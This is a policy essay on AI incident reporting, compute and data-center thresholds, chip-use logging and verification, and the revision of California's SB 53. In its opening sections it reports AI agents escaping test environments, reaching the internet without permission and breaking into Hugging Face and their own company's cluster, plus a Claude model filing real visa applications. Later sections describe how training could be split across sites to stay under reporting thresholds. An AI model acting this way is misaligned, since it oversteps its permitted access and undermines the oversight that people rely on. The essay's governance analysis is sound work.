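| Rule | What OpenAI would have reported | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as the state reads it | Nothing | Never |
| OpenAI's proposal, with a duty to report | The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents on 20 July | 4 August |
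| GovAI's near-miss rule | Agents getting online without permission in late May | About mid-June |
| Periodic reports on unreleased models | The research model and the results of any tests so far | 30 June |

OpenAI's definition would leave out much of what happened inside the company, including the agents' intrusion into its own research cluster. Hoefer (2026) describes another incident, at Anthropic, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A Claude model was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the page failed to load, the model found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department said the episode had not compromised its systems, so it probably falls outside OpenAI's definition too. It would fit Arnold and Llerena's definition, because the behavior was unexpected and affected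 a real government service.

Reporting near misses would give the earliest warning, but it depends on staff recognizing one. The information must also reach someone responsible for reporting, which did not happen at OpenAI. A periodic report is due even if nobody has noticed a problem. From such a report, the state would have learned that the research model existed, though probably not that its agents were exchanging messages.

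The California emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. This is reasonable for ordinary crime, because a report that a thief stole customers' emails from an AI company would add little to what the state knows about AI. A rule could exclude such cases by covering only incidents in which the company's own model broke into a system or left its test environment without being instructed to. The governor's office counts dozens of these incidents recently, a number that a state agency could handle. Near misses would be far more common, since agents often probe the limits of their environment during training. A rule that included them would need a cutoff, such as the model reaching the internet.

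Arnold and Llerena also answer the concern about paperwork. Today's reports are so short that covering more events would add little work for companies, and the law could require detailed reports only for the worst cases. A company could file a brief notice during an incident and explain the rest later.

Monitoring models throughout training adds expense. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could burden smaller developers and protect the leading companies. That risk is small while the law covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, which few small companies can afford to train. It would grow if California extended the duty to all developers.

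Several governments have started to respond. California's November recommendations call for independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of large developers' models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

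In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for this. Federal agencies then published detailed practices, which are voluntary. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most also attract the most criticism. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers could have had escapes without disclosing them. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some reports anonymously. Officials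 could learn from anonymous reports how often models escape, but they would not know which company to ask for details.

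## Reporting of data centers: from the 2024 US draft rule to records of chip use

An incident report depends on someone at the company noticing that a model has misbehaved. A large data center is harder to overlook, because its owner has to arrange land, a power connection and thousands of chips before any model runs there. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for data center hardware as well as a compute threshold for models.

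### The order and the draft rule

According to the text in the Federal Register, the hardware duty applied to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

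Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed the known developers in January 2024 and published a draft rule for regular reports that September. Under the draft, printed in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for the next seven quarters. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated a total of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had to report.

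The draft raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. It also defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning. But the compute threshold applied to each training run rather than to a model's cumulative total. A company could have argued that pretraining with 8 × 10^25 operations and a later round of reinforcement learning with 5 × 10^25 were separate runs, and that neither needed a report.

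The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals the peak speed of about 101,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The order's two thresholds matched in the sense that the smallest reportable cluster could train about one reportable model a month.

The draft rule required BIS to ask about training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of safety tests. A cloud company that owned chips but trained no models would have had little to report on these topics. BIS could have asked about other topics, but the draft did not require it to ask how a cluster's owner or customers divided the cluster's computing time.

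The rule never became final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

### Why chips outlast a training method

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, distillation and teams of agents all run on AI chips. If developers switch from one of these to another, the training compute total in a model report may change a lot, but a data center report remains correct.

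The final training run is also a small part of what these chips do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem used between 2.6 × 10^22 and 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 88 hours, depending on the model's size and how much the agents read. If the chips were as efficient as in training, that would take between about 200 and 23,000 H100s. None of this compute counted toward the training total of the model the agents ran on. A cluster report would have included the chips, whatever OpenAI used them for.

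One part of the 2024 definition, the network speed, does depend on the training method. In training a large model, many racks of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, while racks that only answer requests mostly send out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a speed of about 400 gigabytes per second for the cables between racks, and suggests replacing them with connections of 100 megabytes per second to hinder training while agents keep working. The draft rule's threshold is 300 gigabits (37.5 gigabytes) per second. A data center built only to run agents could have slower links and so escape the rule at any size. A more durable rule would count the chips and require companies to report the network speed.

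### The smallest cluster worth reporting

A government has to decide how small a cluster can be before it stops mattering. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second completes about 1.04 × 10^21 in 30 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time therefore takes about 96,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 takes about 9,600. A developer that can wait longer needs fewer:

| H100s in the cluster | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Approximate power |
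|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 3 days | 29 days | 110 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 11 megawatts |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10^18 | 4.8 months | 4 years | 2 megawatts |

The power figures use OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity at the end of 2025, when it had 1.9 gigawatts of power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

The 2024 threshold corresponds to the top row. It would still identify the leading developers, or at least the companies that rent data centers to them, because each of the five companies in Epoch AI's estimates used more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It would be much less likely to identify a company that nobody was watching. Since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a newcomer with equally good methods could train a very capable model on 10,000 chips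 in about five months.

That suggests a threshold of about 10^19 FLOP per second, a tenth of the 2024 figure. The number of reports would probably be manageable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May. If every chip were in a cluster of 10,000, there would be only 2,000 clusters. The real number must be much lower, because the largest sites have many times more chips. Total computing power is growing quickly, however, so the threshold would need regular revision.

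Data center reporting would still miss some important models. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which about 1,900 chips could supply in two months. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 chips would cover up to 10,000 clusters worldwide, including many that universities and ordinary businesses use for other work. For models that small, officials would probably learn more from a declaration of which models the developer started from and which models' outputs it trained on than from another list of data centers.

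A threshold in megawatts would be easier to check but would go out of date faster. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025, so a site with the same power supply could house much more computing power two years later. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of July 2025, uses a threshold of 100 megawatts of new load. At the 2025 ratio, that is close to the size at which the 2024 draft would have required a report. The order covers sites for inference and synthetic data generation as well as training, but its purpose is to speed up permits, not to collect information about AI.

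### Recording what the chips do

Even with a perfect list of clusters, an official could not tell how they were used. If OpenAI had used all its estimated compute of December 2025 for a single training run, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. It could also have used the same chips during those hours to answer customers' questions, and the list would have been the same.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed that companies log all their chip-hours and regularly publish how they divide them. Each entry would record the chip type, the time, who started the job and what kind of work it was. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, while those for inference would give the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. If an AI agent started a job, the entry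 would identify that agent, so an auditor could see how much research the company's own models were launching.

The company would convert its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI software would then separate "capabilities" work, which helps make models more able, from everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked it. They give this example:

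| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work whose output goes into training | 66% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The log is mainly meant to let companies prove they are slowing down, but it would also fill a gap in existing reports. Epoch AI's middle estimate of Anthropic's compute in December 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. If a company of that size divided its compute as in the example, it would use about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP on capabilities research every three months. That is 24 times California's threshold, even if no single model crossed it.

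Companies can already produce such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure three things, including compute allocation. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are Anthropic's own estimates for a single week, so they don't show how accurate the measurement is.

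The main weakness is the definition of capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit they can't make precise. They would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but many projects are hard to classify. In the Navier–Stokes case, for example, the agents were proving a theorem, which does not improve a model by itself. If OpenAI later trained a model on the agents' work, the same chip-hours would count as capabilities research.

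To discourage companies from labeling capabilities research as something else, each disclosure would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had put outside that category. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results from work they claim as safety research. Auditors would then not have to judge each project, and companies would have little reason to disguise valuable research as safety work, because competitors could read it.

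*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two tasks for an auditor: checking that the chips in the log did what the company says, and making sure there are no chips outside the log. A cluster register would help with the second, because the auditor could compare the log with a list of known hardware.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is reliable enough for a company with strong reasons to mislead. With extra checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the method could show a company moving half its chips from serving customers to research, but it would not be accurate enough to find a single training run. Six percent of Anthropic's estimated compute is about 71,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in around 40 days.

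The shares also don't measure what the research achieved. Even at the highest of the earlier compute estimates, the Navier–Stokes agents would have used less than 0.4% of OpenAI's chip-hours in a two-week report, so an official reading the report could not have picked out the work that solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Similarly, a better training method might triple the value of each operation without changing any of the percentages.

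### Evidence from outside the company

A government can supplement what companies declare with satellite images and building permits, which can reveal a large site during construction. Epoch AI uses both to study data centers. Cooling equipment is visible from above and gives a rough idea of how much power the site will use, which limits the number of chips it can run. These methods work well for finding large buildings but poorly for finding out who uses them.

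Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies show the difference:

| Company | H100-equivalents in December 2025, middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

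The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, whose predecessor xAI owned most of the chips it used. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but outsiders do not know how many go to the AI laboratories rather than to cloud customers or other products. For Anthropic, the low and high figures differ by 875,000, enough for nine clusters of 96,000.

Financial filings offer a partial check. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock-market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own estimate, $8.9 billion would pay for about a million H100s running continuously for six months, which is within Epoch AI's range for December 2025.

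The true number depends on the prices Anthropic pays, which outsiders do not know. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained in early November that the company had not filed its contracts for computing power or revealed how much it paid each supplier. Spending is also rising so fast that an old filing is a poor guide to current spending. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

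*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates several other sources by how soon a government could use them:

| Source | What it shows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power records and heat images | A large site and roughly how hard it is working | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now, one provider at a time |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who the customer is and who owns it | Near-term |
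| Software that classifies workloads | Whether the chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research and development |

Power records cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms. They are most useful when combined with other records, such as reported chip counts. If a company reports 10,000 chips at a site that draws 100 megawatts, an inspector has a good reason to visit, because the site is using far more power than that many chips should need.

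Executive Order 14110 also included identity checks. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers, including those of their foreign resellers, who trained large models. The interim definition covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign company training a model with half as much compute would not have appeared in these reports.

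A separate proposal by Egan and Heim would have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached some fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At the speed assumed above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours and 10^26 takes about 69 million. Cloud companies already count these hours for billing. But the total would include both training and inference, so many of the warnings would concern popular services.

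### Telling training from inference

Software can sometimes detect from the outside what a cluster is doing. Training keeps the chips and the links between them busy in a steady pattern, while the load from customers' requests rises and falls. Such software reached 95% accuracy on data from an MIT supercomputer, covering ten kinds of model. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

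The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is inference, because the model is attempting tasks. When agents write code for the next model, the chips they run on may not be training anything. A classifier could correctly identify 80% of a company's chips as running finished models even if most of that work served research. An official needs records like those Dean and Larsen propose to find out what the work was for.

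Engineers are trying to make such records hard to fake. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record the traffic on a cluster's network links. The company keeps the recordings, which contain business secrets, and gives the inspector only digital fingerprints of them. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the company has to load the matching recordings into a secure computer, which checks them and releases only an answer in an agreed format. If the company changed a recording afterward, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

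In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, which builds tools of this kind, lists examples of what they might prove. A company might show that certain chips ran only inference, or that the model it uses internally is one that has passed certain tests. The second claim could be more useful to a regulator because it connects the hardware to a particular model.

It is uncertain how soon any of this will work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or in the near future. But David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote on 1 December that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Part of the disagreement comes from their different purposes. Counting chips with the owner's help is possible today, while David is concerned with a treaty between rival states,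 each of which would have a reason to cheat.

Meters inside the chips would give the strongest evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the counters that H100s already have, but a determined owner could tamper with them. The second spreads about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, and each block lets part of the chip work only until a licensed allowance of computing runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but they don't share a protective casing. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.

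The paper suggests starting with adapted counters where companies cooperate, and using sealed processors later for international agreements. Tamper-resistant meters are still years from widespread use, so a cluster register that starts sooner would have to rely on declarations, bills and inspections.

### Training spread over many sites

The best-known technical objection is that a developer could train one model across several data centers, none large enough to require reporting. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released o1, argues that developers can use any single-facility threshold to work out how small to keep each site. Leading companies also have legitimate reasons to develop this method, since five two-gigawatt sites are easier to connect to the grid than one ten-gigawatt site.

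Chips in different places have to exchange updates constantly, and the speed of light in fiber-optic cable limits how fast they can do so. It was unclear in 2024 whether the method would work across data centers with different owners or different types of chip. The essay describes training on millions of home computers as possible in principle but unlikely.

For known companies, the remedy is to report the total number of chips each company controls across all its sites, since splitting a run over ten locations does not change that total. The 2024 draft partly adopted this approach by dropping the reference to a single data center, but it still covered only machines connected by "data center networking" of over 300 gigabits per second. A company could have argued that links between cities did not count.

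A company total would not reveal a developer that hides its identity and rents small amounts from many providers. Detecting such a developer would require providers to share customer information with each other or with the government. Lower thresholds for each site would also make such splitting harder. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, a developer would have to spread 96,000 chips across at least ten sites to stay below it, each with its own lease, power supply and staff who might talk.

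### Rented chips and foreign sites

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. The 2023 order applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, which most naturally means the supplier. So an official could have received a full report on an Amazon data center without learning that Anthropic was using it.

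The simplest solution is for both sides to report. The owner would list its large customers and the developer its suppliers. An official could then compare the lists and ask for an explanation of any chips that appeared on only one. The government would have to set rules for chips that both companies could count. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The chips that run Claude for those customers could reasonably go in Anthropic's total or the cloud company's, but should not go in both.

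Foreign data centers are harder to check, because a government needs permission to inspect a building in another country. The 2024 draft rule covered American companies "including foreign branches", so a company could not have avoided reporting by moving chips to a branch abroad. A subsidiary incorporated under foreign law might have fallen outside the wording, and a foreign company with no American parent certainly would have.

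The United States can also influence some of these sites by attaching conditions to exports of advanced chips. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal is a security consultant, approved by the Commerce Department, for a group of AI chips at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. The firm discloses this role in *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a paper that favors such arrangements and therefore the firm's own business. Besides its security work, such a consultant could confirm each quarter how many chips were on site and who was using them. This would work only where the operator wanted American chips enough to accept the conditions. For data centers in China that run on Chinese or smuggled chips, the US government would have to rely on satellite images, heat, power use and its intelligence agencies.

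## California's revision of its law: covering models or companies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two tests to decide which developers have to explain what they do with their chips. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state must review both tests by 1 January 2027. Politicians and companies already disagree about whether to lower the compute threshold or choose the companies directly.

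### Who has to report what

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue | None |
| A model above 10^26 FLOP, revenue up to $500 million | Short transparency report at release; incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| A model above 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments at release, and summaries of any assessments of internal use |

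An official would learn very little from the short transparency report. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It does not have to include compute or test results. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer would not be fined for skipping its report.

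Most of the law therefore applies only when a developer meets both tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models were above the compute threshold.

Two hypothetical companies show the problem. Larkfield, an AI laboratory with $3 billion in revenue, has a model as good as any in the world, but its methods are so efficient that training the model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Brightmart, a retail chain with $40 billion in revenue, trained a general-purpose shopping assistant from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $85 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The training was inefficient, and the assistant is worse than models anyone can download for free.

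Larkfield has no duties under SB 53, including incident reporting. The law's special whistleblower protections do not cover its staff, though California's general ones do. Brightmart has to publish a safety framework, review it every year and summarize its risk assessments. In the EU, Brightmart could argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but SB 53 has no equivalent procedure.

Larkfield is plausible, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law would not cover the smaller ones, because SB 53's framework, transparency reports and incident reports all concern a company's frontier models. If a company had an old model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a newer, stronger one trained with 7 × 10^25, it would have to report only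 on the old one.

The definition also applies before the reporting requirements do. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to notify the state. If it has little revenue and no incidents, officials may first learn about the model at release.

### The yearly review

The Legislature expected the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. The first two definitions should follow the frontier of AI development, and the third should cover "well-resourced" developers.

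The department has to consider comments from the public and similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should also prefer definitions that let a company find out before training whether the law covers it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Applied to the main candidates, those last three criteria give roughly this picture:

| Possible trigger | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders check it? |
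|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's plans | Only with detailed counting rules | Roughly, but not close to the threshold |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones |
| Spending on AI research | Yes, from last year's accounts | Only with a definition of AI research | Partly, from accounts and chip purchases |
| All the chips a developer uses | Yes | Mostly, apart from shared chips | Partly, from suppliers and satellite images |
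| Measured ability | No | Only with agreed tests | Yes after release |

These criteria favor triggers that are easy to administer. Revenue meets them best, although it is the least related to how dangerous a model is. Measured capability is the most closely related to danger but the hardest to determine early. The department could still recommend a capability-based trigger, because the statute only requires it to consider the criteria.

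The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power in the last weeks before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal among the changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Other changes on the list raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

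Leaving the decision to legislators can reasonably be defended, since the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have been choosing whom it could prosecute. But a regulation could have lowered the threshold soon after Anthropic's disclosure, without waiting for bills in the next legislative session.

The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed its compute figures in December. Commenters could not have discussed either event, but the department can still consider both because the law requires it to assess recent developments. The review covers only the three definitions of who and what the law applies to. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the state reads as excluding the July breach from reporting.

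### What the state published in November

The department does not appear to have published any recommended definitions by early December. The report that California released on 18 November came from a different process. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety rules, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, wrote the report with advice from four outside experts.

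Besides broader incident reporting and independent testing, the report calls for power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The summary from the Governor of California contains no new definition of a frontier model or developer, but it says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would include a three-person business that fine-tunes a model to answer emails. The phrase more likely means all companies that the law covers now or will cover after the revision, in which case the scope of the recommendation depends on the definitions that are still missing.

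In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will affect California's handling of AI risk for years. They do not choose between covering models and covering companies in their summary. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office.

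### The argument for covering companies

Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, had already argued for company-based triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie paper written with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They proposed that rules for frontier AI apply to the largest developers as organizations. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research and development. In their view, the risk comes from everything such a company does, including its experiments, security and internal use of models, and not just from the properties of one finished model.

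A company-based trigger fits several of the cases since 2024 in which capability grew with little or no added training compute. A covered company would still have to report if the next advance came from a method nobody has thought of yet. The trigger also applies to research models that the developer never releases.

A spending threshold for AI companies would work roughly like US bank supervision. Supervisors apply stricter rules to a bank once its total assets are large enough, and the bank can't avoid them by dividing its lending into many small loans. Similarly, an AI company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its research into many training runs.

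Another advantage of covering companies is that the list would change slowly. A regulator could get to know ten companies and their staff, and ask better questions each year. With a compute threshold, the regulator has to decide for each model whether two training runs belong together and whether synthetic data counts.

But changing which developers the law covers would do little if their reports still covered only models above 10^26. If California applied its law to every developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and changed nothing else, Larkfield would be covered but would have no frontier model to report on. The state would also have to change what the reports cover, for example to a company's most capable models, whether or not it has released them.

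A ballot initiative proposed in California took this approach further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would have created a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined partly by whether they do substantial AI research in California. A company could respond by moving its researchers to another state. A trigger based on worldwide spending would not depend on where researchers work, though California would still need some legal connection to the company.

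### Small firms, affiliates and open models

The main objection is that a small company can build a very capable model. Suppose Tindale, a third invented company, is a start-up with revenue of $60 million and methods as good as Larkfield's. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 35 million GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, or $70 million at $2 an hour. Including staff and experiments, Tindale might spend only $200 million a year, far below a threshold meant for the largest developers. If it distilled a stronger model instead, it could spend much less.

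In 2025, the Legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation. Better training methods have since made this concern more urgent.

Another weakness of revenue is that it measures sales rather than research, and a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, it also lags behind growth. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Research spending would be a better guide for such companies, but they could shift some of that spending to contractors, and accountants would have to decide whether customer-support engineers or data labelers count as research staff.

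SB 53 adds up the revenue of the developer, anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and any company under the same control, so a corporation cannot avoid the revenue threshold by placing its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But the law does not define control. A start-up that gets most of its money and all its chips from one large minority shareholder could argue that the investor's revenue does not count. The rule can also overstate a developer's resources, since a tiny research team owned by a carmaker counts as well-resourced even if the carmaker gives it very little.

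Developers of open models are the hardest to cover well with a company-based rule. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53, so a developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to publish a transparency report. But a developer that gives its model away may earn little, and then it has to publish only the short version. Nobody can recall the weights after people have downloaded them, so a risk assessment before release is more important for an open model than for a paid service.

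People who modify an open model are usually too small to meet any test applied to companies. Under SB 53, the modified model's compute total includes the original training, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if they use enough compute themselves to meet the threshold. This sensibly spares hobbyists, but it also means that nobody has to report on the new version, even if someone has removed its safety training.

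Given these objections, a company-based trigger would need to supplement another trigger. It could cover the few largest organizations continuously, while a compute threshold or capability test covered unusual models from other developers.

### 10^25 or 10^26

Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, the same figure the EU uses. The company's draft federal bill, which became public in October, classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

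Safety advocates objected to a different part of the draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). They said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. On 20 October, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

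Sacks returned to the compute threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times too low. He also argued that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors. Anthropic's disclosure four days later considerably weakened the first argument. Some of the largest models may well be near 10^27 FLOP, but even a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of this year's Claude models.

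The argument about cost is stronger, because many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP and computing keeps getting cheaper. But "most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration for the next few years. The forecast is for 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and many of them will probably come from large companies.

California's two-part structure could remove much of the cost that worries Sacks. If the state lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 but kept the $500 million revenue test, Larkfield would have the full set of duties, while Tindale would only have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents. To be useful, the short report would need more information, perhaps the training compute and the main test results, which a developer normally knows already. The state could also raise the threshold again as computing gets cheaper.

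A federal law could settle the matter for California. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure. A federal law could also override SB 53.

### A bill for the five fastest laboratories

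On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which defines its scope by company. Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of the bill's sponsors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said that the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

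The companies would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The reports resemble the compute disclosures that Dean and Larsen proposed, which would be made every two weeks. The state would learn about research that never produces a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as long as the evaluators can agree on which work counts as safety.

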